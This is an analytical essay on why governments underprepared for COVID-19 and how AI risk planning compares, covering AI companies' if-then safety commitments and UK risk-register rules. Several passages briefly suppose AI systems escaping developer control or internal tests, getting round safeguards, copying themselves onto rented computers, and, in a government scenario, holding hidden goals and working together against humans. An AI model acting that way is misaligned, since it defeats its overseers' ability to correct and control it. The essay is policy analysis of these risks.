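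Some of the coverage misreported the warning. Medical Xpress' *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people* (2019) reported that 80 million people could die in less than 36 hours, but that was the time the disease might take to spread around the world.

The board had also reviewed the advice given after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, and found that governments had implemented many of the recommendations poorly or not at all. It described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them when it subsides (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen*, 2019).

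American officials had rehearsed for a pandemic much like COVID-19 before it happened. McGillivray's article in The Conversation describes Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise simulating a virus that spread from China and could have killed almost 600,000 people in the United States. Two years earlier, outgoing Obama officials had taken Trump's aides through an imaginary influenza outbreak a week before the inauguration.

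Warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and experts also warn of disasters that never come. The pandemic warnings are more persuasive than most because experts described the type of disease and pointed out in advance that governments weren't ready for it, though they didn't give a date.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain has the most detailed public record of what happened to such warnings inside a government. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) sets out the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Hallett chairs. The Inquiry obtained more than 200 witness statements on preparedness and could compel people to hand over documents.

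British officials had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk since 2005, and had said so in a public risk register since 2008. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic is 14% over five years and 60% over thirty. Many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

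The government's risk assessments contained two "reasonable worst-case" scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease. They assumed very different numbers of deaths:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded about 225,700 deaths involving COVID-19, even with lockdowns and vaccines. That was more than 1,100 times the 2019 figure for a new disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

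The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. The government's scientific advisers had said that another new disease was likely but that they couldn't estimate its impact. The health department still used SARS as its only model. Officials who read the assessment would have concluded that an outbreak of any new disease except influenza would stay small.

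The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, had a more serious defect. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, that means:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy treated containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible, so it focused on how to cope with these deaths and gave little attention to preventing them. Being "well prepared" meant being able to manage that many deaths.

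Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when the pandemic began, so he had some reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him about the failure to plan for prevention, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he "half" agreed. A system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating those infected could have helped against many diseases, but Britain's could handle only small numbers of cases.

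Officials had discovered many of these gaps in rehearsals. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that grew to 50 confirmed cases. Participants asked how South Korea had controlled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and no one finished the paper or the quarantine planning.

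In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 hypothetical deaths. The participants found that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The government set up a board to fix the problems, but the board didn't meet for a year after November 2018.

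Countries that had suffered from SARS or MERS did better against COVID-19 than Britain, which had had one confirmed case of SARS. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built up spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It detected COVID-19 cases in January 2020 and rapidly isolated people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted international travel early.

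Two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agreed. She also warned that false alarms are expensive and make people cynical about later warnings. But she criticised the British government for not assessing the risk of a new virus reaching pandemic scale, which she said it could have done.

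### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett made ten recommendations, several of which would make plans less dependent on one forecast. Governments would assess a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as deal with its consequences. They would reassess their strategy and hold a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years. They would publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, to stop officials from quietly dropping the lessons as they had after Exercise Alice.

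Before 2020, each type of emergency had a lead department, and the committees beneath it were so tangled that lawyers called the Inquiry's charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". Hallett also recommends that each government have one senior ministerial committee for emergencies that affect the whole of society. Outside "red teams" would challenge officials' assumptions, and an independent statutory body would advise the government on how ready the country is.

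She also endorsed advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering that officials should not set priorities mainly by likelihood, because it is hard to assess with confidence for every risk. They should look more at how bad an event would be and what they could do about it, which is close to capability-based planning. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit until 2020, objected that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through several scenarios for every pandemic risk.

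Officials who accept that objection still have to decide which scenarios to drop. Britain's choice would have been less damaging if someone had checked whether each capability in the influenza plan would also work against a different virus. Spare laboratories probably would have been useful against one, though antiviral drugs for influenza might not have been.

### Disease X

Since February 2018, the WHO's list of diseases that most urgently need research has included "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, describes COVID-19 in *Disease X* as the first Disease X since the WHO coined the term.

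A placeholder has no symptoms or death rate, so researchers can't prepare a specific treatment for it, but they can prepare what they would need for any new disease. CEPI wants the world to be ready to tackle a new disease within 100 days of identifying it. Hallett recommends "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and adapt when an outbreak begins. For example, they could settle the main procedures for a trial of treatments before knowing which drugs it would test.

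Disease X is a known unknown rather than a black swan, because people can confidently expect a new disease without knowing which animal it will come from.

Disease X had been on the WHO's list for almost two years when the pandemic began, but listing it did not prepare Britain. The list was for setting research priorities, and British officials had no matching scenario that would have required them to plan for large-scale testing or quarantine.

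The WHO has since made the idea more specific by setting priorities for whole families of pathogens. ANRS (2026), the French agency for research on infectious diseases, reports that the WHO and several research institutions have launched international research networks organised around these families. Work on one member of a family may help against a relative that nobody has seen yet, much as research on SARS gave scientists a head start on COVID-19. Scientists could still be unprepared for a disease from a neglected family.

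### The label, the scenario and the voters

Britain's failure has at least three possible explanations: officials thought a pandemic was unforeseeable, planned for the wrong one, or had too little reason to prepare for any.

Calling COVID-19 a black swan can't have caused Britain's neglect of pandemic preparation, because the neglect came first. Officials wrote the flawed strategy in 2011, failed to act on the lessons of Exercise Alice in 2016 and let the readiness board lapse in 2018. Before 2020 they had also put a pandemic at the top of their list of risks and given it a probability, so they weren't dismissing pandemics as black swans.

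The label did become an excuse afterwards. Hallett records that several witnesses and government departments, including Hancock and lawyers for the health department, tried to call the pandemic a black swan. She rejected the description because, after SARS and MERS, a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable. This is good evidence for the second half of McGillivray's warning, that people who had failed to prepare would use the label in their defence.

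The economist Ryan Bourne, quoted in the Indian newspaper Mint, argues that the black swan label suits chief executives as well as politicians. A company that kept no reserves, for instance, has a better case for a bailout if nobody could have foreseen the pandemic.

Planning for the wrong scenario explains more of what went wrong in Britain, including the small number of isolation beds, the lack of mass testing and the absence of any plan for a lockdown. New Zealand made a similar mistake. In 2017, a researcher there began modelling the conditions under which closing the border might be worth the economic cost. According to the researcher's account, published by the country's Public Health Communication Centre, health officials turned down a research proposal on the grounds that New Zealand would never close its border in a pandemic. Border closure and managed isolation later became the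 country's most effective measures against COVID-19.

But Britain was also badly prepared for influenza, and its decision to plan for influenza doesn't explain that. Exercise Cygnus tested the scenario that officials had chosen and showed that the response was inadequate, but little changed. By August 2017, when Hammond warned that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work, the government knew what was missing and wasn't paying for it.

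Weak incentives could explain why governments underprepare for pandemics. At an annual risk of 3%, a minister who serves three years has only about a 9% chance of facing one. The minister must pay for preparation immediately, but a successor will probably get the benefit.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters. They compared federal spending with presidential votes in 3,141 counties from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national trends and lasting differences between counties. If relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

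The neglected spending appears to have been a bargain. An extra 1% of preparedness spending, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, was associated with roughly $49 million less damage in the next cycle, a saving of more than $7 for each dollar spent. Levees and other defences last longer than one election cycle, so Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 for each dollar, after allowing for interest and wear. They caution that this is an average, so the next dollar will save less if governments do the most urgent projects first.

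The reason voters behave like this is less clear. They responded to relief only when it came as direct payments to people, such as compensation for lost crops, not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. They gave no more credit for spending in the year before an election than for earlier spending, so short memory doesn't seem to be the main reason. Preparation spending mostly funds shared benefits, and the damage it prevents is hard to see.

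The study covers floods, storms and similar disasters in one country, and British voters may not treat pandemic planning in exactly the same way. There are also exceptions. After September 11, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which voters could see every time they flew. A year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of Californian voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood defences, most of it for levees that many of them would never need.

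That sort of enthusiasm may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the fall was probably smaller than it looks. Governments lose interest too. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's flood protection. It was due to be finished in 1978 but was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

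Personal experience may affect preparation more than warnings or probabilities do. Frankel (2020), in *Foreseeable Unforeseeables*, complained that political leaders take notice only of disasters that killed many of their own citizens within living memory. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 675,000 Americans but was too long ago to count, and Ebola's 11,000 deaths were in West Africa. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, since both prepared after outbreaks of their own. Britain does too, since the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to be mild and Hallett thinks this gave the government a false sense of security.

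### What changed after 2020

The label could still have affected preparation for the next pandemic, which is what McGillivray feared most. Britain's record since 2020 is mixed. The government put more general pandemic scenarios into its 2022 risk assessment and published a new strategy for biological threats in 2023, with early detection as one of its four main aims. These are sensible corrections, and officials wouldn't have made them if they had decided that COVID-19 was too unusual to learn from.

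The UK government committed less money than its plans might suggest. Its resilience framework of December 2022 set some deadlines as late as 2030. In June 2023, Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's crisis unit, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that there was no new money for the framework and that "there might be less money". In July 2024, the influenza strategy that ministers had abandoned in 2020 was still officially unchanged.

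The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that the governments of the UK had responded to the recommendations by January 2025. A better test will be whether Britain keeps the essentials of the testing and tracing systems it built during the pandemic, since a formal response is easier to produce than laboratory capacity. Internationally, the research networks that ANRS described in April 2026 show that scientists have continued to prepare for unknown diseases. They don't show whether governments are spending more or less on hospitals, stockpiles and disease surveillance than they did in 2021.

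Even a sharp fall in that spending would not prove McGillivray right. The Monitoring Board described the cycle of panic and neglect in 2019, before anyone called COVID-19 a black swan, so spending might have fallen without the label. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to compare several years of spending in countries that suffered similar losses but whose leaders described the pandemic differently. Without that comparison, weak incentives are the simpler explanation for Britain's lack of new money.

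### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some lessons from pandemic preparedness apply to AI. A government can rank a danger as a top risk, rehearse for it and still be unready. It can also prepare so thoroughly for one disaster that it overlooks a similar one. If officials practised only for cyberattacks carried out with AI, for example, they might have no plan for a model that escaped its developer's control. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities help in many of them. For AI, these might include staff who can test a model and the legal power to shut one down.

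Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation measures for when a dangerous AI capability has already spread. These would be useful in that event, but a government that planned for nothing else would repeat the error Britain made in its 2011 strategy, when it assumed that nobody could contain a virus. A mild AI accident could also reassure people, as the 2009 influenza pandemic did, when it should prompt them to ask what a worse one would have done.

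The comparison between pandemics and advanced AI is weakest on probability. British officials could count three pandemics in a century and estimate a 3% chance of one each year. That estimate is a starting point, but it doesn't measure how bad the next pandemic will be, because pandemic deaths have a fat tail. The risk is also probably rising as people travel more and disturb more animal habitats. Advanced AI has no comparable record from which to estimate a rate. Kay notes that natural processes are more likely to stay the same over time than business, finance and politics, and AI development depends on all three.

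Early warning is easier for AI than for pandemics because people build AI on purpose. Scientists think that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about 750,000 of which could infect humans and cause epidemics. Nobody can monitor them all, but the most capable AI models come from a small number of known companies. A government can ask those companies what they are training, test the models before release and require reports of accidents. Monitoring becomes harder once a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

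Known companies may also have reasons to keep quiet. Hallett observes that countries have little incentive to report outbreaks and strong incentives not to. An AI company that reported a dangerous test result might similarly face delays, lost customers or new rules. Developers and their investors also stand to make a great deal of money from more capable AI, whereas hardly anyone profits when a virus spreads. The incentives that weakened pandemic planning could therefore be even worse for AI.

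Governments can delay the training or release of an AI model while they prepare for it, which they can't do with most pandemics. This works only if they can enforce the delay and developers elsewhere don't carry on.

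## What company and government planning documents assume

AI companies have promised to hold back their own models in certain circumstances, and governments have risk registers, scenarios and reporting laws for emergencies. Institutions can plan this way with little difficulty when they don't know when a danger will occur. But some of the rules in these documents leave out any danger that nobody has named, measured or given a likelihood, even if nobody has judged it unimportant.

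### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, chooses a test for it, and promises to take a particular measure if a model turns out to have it. For example, the capability might be helping someone with a basic knowledge of biology to make a known pathogen. The company could give volunteers laboratory-planning problems and let only half of them use the model. If that half did much better, the company would have to block answers that give such help and secure the model against theft before releasing it.

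METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. As Mengesha and colleagues observe, these commitments specify who will act and how, without predicting when the capability will appear.

Planning safeguards requires a rough estimate of how fast models improve. A company that tests every six months and takes another three to install safeguards has to allow for nine months of progress. If the capability doubles every four months, it will grow almost fivefold in that time (2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8), so the company should act once a model reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the company can wait until about two-fifths. A sudden jump in capability could use up either margin.

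The company also has to name the threat in advance, because nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". The framework requires a threat to be plausible, measurable and severe, among other conditions. These are reasonable conditions for a threshold, but requiring a threat to be measurable excludes dangers that people take seriously and can't yet test for. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet its conditions, and it commits to studying them but not to a set response. Its first framework, from December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

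If-then commitments therefore suit white and grey swans but offer little protection against a true black swan. A company could improve that protection by tying some measures to a model's general ability. For example, it might promise a month of restricted use for any model that can complete projects twice as long as its predecessor could, whatever the extra ability is useful for. This rule would also delay some harmless models.

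### What three companies have promised

Anthropic used to make the simplest promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

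Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Mengesha and his co-authors, it would now slow down only if its rivals take measures that others can verify. TIME reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The new structure fits both descriptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports with rules for external review. One appendix contains notes on the old safety levels, and another covers commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has the same structure.

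OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

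In the same update, OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. A year later it put manipulation back in a formal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices align with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, so the new laws probably did more than any forecast to lengthen the list of dangers.

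Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) centres on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. The company's staff test for these levels throughout a model's life and prepare safeguards in advance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes a higher standard of security against misuse, which adds protection from insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. It criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says on its website that it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

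Mengesha and his co-authors say that the companies' thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare them, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. For example, one company might set its threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and another at helping an expert design a new one. Each could truthfully announce that its latest model was below its own threshold, although the second company's model might be far more dangerous.

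There is some evidence that companies do halt development over safety concerns. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had done so, then resumed after adding new safeguards. This is how an if-then commitment should work, but outsiders have only the companies' word for what prompted the halt and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

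A longer halt would be harder to sustain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for a slowdown. Like the players in the threshold experiments, the companies may fail to cooperate even when they all take the danger seriously.

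### Early warning inside the companies

An if-then commitment depends on the quality of the testing behind it, so it matters whether outsiders can check the results. Anthropic's current policy has sections on how the company selects external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. OpenAI's governance framework has a section on input from outside experts.

Outside reviews are less useful if the public sees too little of them, or sees them too late. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If a capability doubles every four months and a warning takes two months to reach the public, developers may by then have models about 40% more capable.

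Evaluators working inside a company could notice things that no threshold covers. If they read internal reports and talked to engineers every day, they might learn that a model had found an unexpected way around a safeguard, even if nobody had written a test for it. That would give some early warning of dangers nobody had imagined, particularly if the evaluators could choose what to investigate. If somebody else set them a narrow task, that person would have to guess where the surprises would be.

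The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government study of possible futures, projects that AI systems will become harder to evaluate as they become more capable. Running several tests would help only if they didn't share a weakness. If they all relied on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, they could all miss a problem that didn't appear there.

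Governments also get some early warning. According to the same September Axios article, the White House has set up a voluntary review that can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. In a month, officials could test the model for known dangers and warn hospitals or banks, but they would not have time to build a response from scratch.

### The plans for "the day after"

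Reports in October 2026 that AI companies were planning for a catastrophic AI event came from one Axios article, Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). Tom's Hardware published its version the next day, and both it and Slashdot credited Axios.

The Tom's Hardware retelling also changed the emphasis. Its headline describes companies "running scenarios of a runaway AI wreaking havoc", while Curi's subject is the public and political revolt that executives expect afterwards. Executives do work through worst-case scenarios, but Curi reports that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. They think new regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

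The executives expect a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when AI agents escape from a company's internal tests, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model that is already available. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios but doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

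Such an attack would be a white swan to the insiders who expect it. If it happens, a company will find it hard to claim that nobody in the industry could have imagined it, because Curi's article is already public.

OpenAI's governance framework is a better guide to how a company would handle the attack itself, because it has procedures for detecting and triaging a serious incident, investigating it, limiting the harm and reporting it to the authorities. A company can follow these procedures for an incident it didn't predict, as long as someone detects it.

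### How a risk drops off the British register

The British government's main list of dangers is the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is its public version. Mengesha and his co-authors say the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

Official guidance confirms both rules. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials require a "credible possibility" that the event will happen within two years. In general, this means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 probability in the next year. An attack can also qualify if there is credible evidence that somebody intends to carry it out and is able to, and that the country is vulnerable. (The guidance converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001% at one point, which is a hundred times too low. The correct figure is 0.001%.)

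The guidance is undated, and the government has since relaxed at least one of its rules. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but keep the two-year limit for malicious threats, which change faster. The lowest likelihood band is "<0.2%", and the guide's description of its method mentions no minimum likelihood. For each risk, planners use the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

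The older guidance also allowed officials to exclude a risk without finding it improbable. They could place it "under review" because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Loss of control over AI is an obvious candidate. A House of Lords Library briefing describes theoretical ways it could happen, but says its likelihood and severity are uncertain. An official who agreed could leave the risk out and still follow the guidance.

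The omission would then affect later planning. Each risk in the assessment has a lead department, which writes a worst-case scenario for it, and planners use those scenarios to decide what the country needs. A risk that is left out has no scenario, so nobody has to work out which powers or staff it would require. Leaving out a risk because it can't be assessed therefore has much the same effect as assuming it won't happen.

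AI appears in the government's plans mostly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these, and the guide to the 2026 register gives AI as an example alongside climate change. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that officials keep all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on July 14. Its guide mentions several new risks, including failures of digital systems and attacks on data infrastructure, but loss of control isn't among them.

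The chronic label suits the gradual loss of jobs or of trust in the news, but not a model that copies itself onto rented computers over a weekend. The government partly allows for this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen sudden emergencies, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier. Parallel Parliament records Jarvis's statement that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. However, a danger can be on one organisation's list without anyone preparing for it, as happened with Disease X before COVID-19.

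Disease X also shows that the register can include a danger whose cause nobody has identified. The 2026 edition puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% over five years and gives it the highest score for impact. Officials don't know when such a pandemic would start, but they have a record of past pandemics to work from.

For AI they would have to rely on expert judgement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These are worldwide figures, so the chance of severe harm in Britain would be lower, and the researchers may simply be too pessimistic. Yet the risk would pass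 the old minimum even if officials accepted only a hundredth of the estimate:

| Share of the estimate accepted | Chance by the end of 2030 | Band in the 2026 register | Annual chance compared with the old minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12% | 5–25% | About 2,800 times |
| A tenth | 1.2% | 1–5% | About 270 times |
| A hundredth | 0.12% | Under 0.2% | About 27 times |

The last column spreads the risk evenly over four and a half years. If officials accepted the whole estimate, the risk would be in the same likelihood band as Disease X. They might reasonably reject the estimate altogether, because nobody can check such estimates against past catastrophes. But the obstacle would then be the lack of evidence, since the risk is large enough to count under any plausible reading of the estimate.

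The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* considers only the key risks and looks no further than 2025 because AI is hard to assess. It cites the speed of progress and the lack of agreed ways to measure models. A short horizon suits a forecast, because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. It is less suitable for deciding which safeguards to build, since some take longer to prepare than the period the assessment covers.

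The assessment's method may change again. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July, says officials are reviewing the method, partly so they can consider more than one scenario for each risk. They will start applying the results in 2027. The Cabinet Office had already commissioned a review of the 2019 method in 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, so changing the process is taking years.

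### Government plans that need no likelihood

The UK government has also planned for AI without estimating probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, describes five futures and deliberately leaves out how likely each one is. According to the report, scenarios help policymakers deal with "deep uncertainty", which no amount of data or calculation can resolve.

The team started in 2023 with five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those it considered implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth factor by separating job losses from the spread of AI, and rewrites the stories.

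In the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. The slowdown in this scenario could still leave institutions more likely to be surprised by a later breakthrough. In the most extreme scenario, Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost every intellectual task from 2029. They have acquired hidden goals during training, have significant control over critical systems and can work together against human interests. A department can test a policy against both scenarios without deciding which is more likely.

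The method still involves some judgement about likelihood, since the team had to decide which combinations were implausible. The bigger limitation is that the scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the British government. This makes them useful for testing different policies, but they don't specify which department would take charge in Take-Off or what powers it would need. Scenarios also go out of date. The government published the first set in April 2025, two years after work on it began, and the new edition says AI has advanced dramatically since 2023.

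For the National Capabilities Assessment, officials reviewed all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their conclusions. Mengesha and his co-authors consider the assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But the Cabinet Office says it measures readiness against official worst-case scenarios. If none of them involves losing control of an AI system, officials can find all 23 capabilities adequate without asking whether anyone could shut such a system down. General capabilities would still help with consequences such as a power cut.

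The government could easily fix this by also testing the 23 capabilities against Take-Off, since it already has both documents and the Government Office for Science helped with both. The capability-based pilot by Mengesha and his co-authors offers a more detailed way to connect scenarios to capabilities.

Researchers in the United States have concentrated on particular kinds of crisis. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued for planning how to respond if people lose control of an AI system, and offered a first outline of such a plan. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't show that any agency is ready to use it. A year earlier, Wasil and colleagues examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. Mengesha and his co-authors say that work of this kind covers one class of threat in depth and leaves out the rest. They also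 cite a government document, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for its updates to incident-response plans.

Some parts of a response would also depend on other countries. A government can cut off an AI system's computing power most easily if the data centre is on its own territory. Britain might need American help to stop a system running in Virginia, and the two governments would do better to agree on the procedure in advance. Mengesha and his co-authors cite research by the British policy institute Chatham House, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

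Incident-reporting laws rely least on prediction, because companies must report serious harm whether or not anyone foresaw it. Regulators could learn about an unimagined danger from a small accident before that danger caused a large one. Mengesha and his co-authors list three such laws: the EU's duty to report serious incidents, which has applied since August 2, 2026; California's law, which has applied since January 2026; and New York's, which will apply from January 2027.

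However, reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and somebody has to act on them. Mengesha and his co-authors argue that these laws assume some agency can trace an incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify how the state would do this. In their pilot, they rated 13 capabilities and judged that a government couldn't improvise 12 of them once a crisis had begun. A regulator might receive an excellent report about a model copying itself across the internet and still be unable to stop it.

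### What causes the gaps

These documents' rules for uncertain risks don't use the term "black swan". British officials refer to "deep uncertainty" and "not enough evidence", and the companies refer to capabilities and risk levels. If the label has influenced the plans, it has done so indirectly, by making people think AI is impossible to assess.

The kind of document also helps explain the gaps. British officials narrowed one assessment because AI was hard to assess, while other officials wrote five scenarios because its future was deeply uncertain. An assessment has to give a likelihood, so uncertainty is a reason to leave things out. Scenario writers don't have to say how likely each future is, so they can respond to uncertainty by describing more of them.

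Rules that require a prediction therefore better explain the gap in the British register. They also make the critics' fear more plausible than the label's absence suggests. If an adviser tells officials that nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of AI, the older guidance gives them a reason to exclude it, even if they are neither fatalistic nor lazy. Calling the risk a black swan could have the same effect if officials took it to mean that no assessment was possible. OpenAI's requirement that a threat be measurable creates a similar problem.

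Competition explains more about the companies' weaker promises than unpredictability does. Anthropic made slowing down conditional on its rivals, and OpenAI allowed itself to release a critical-risk model if a rival did so first. Both conditions would apply even if a test had just shown that a model was dangerous, which is when an if-then commitment matters most.

Cost probably matters too, but it can't explain every gap. Choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis would be cheap, yet Mengesha and his co-authors found that nobody in the British government is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

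The next few years should make it easier to tell these explanations apart. The new method, which takes effect in 2027, will let officials consider several scenarios for each risk. If they then add a loss-of-control scenario, the old rules were probably the main obstacle. If they still leave it out, money, politics or honest doubt about the danger will be more likely explanations. For the companies, the test would be an agreement to slow down that each could verify the others were keeping, because Anthropic's stated reason for not slowing down alone would no longer apply.
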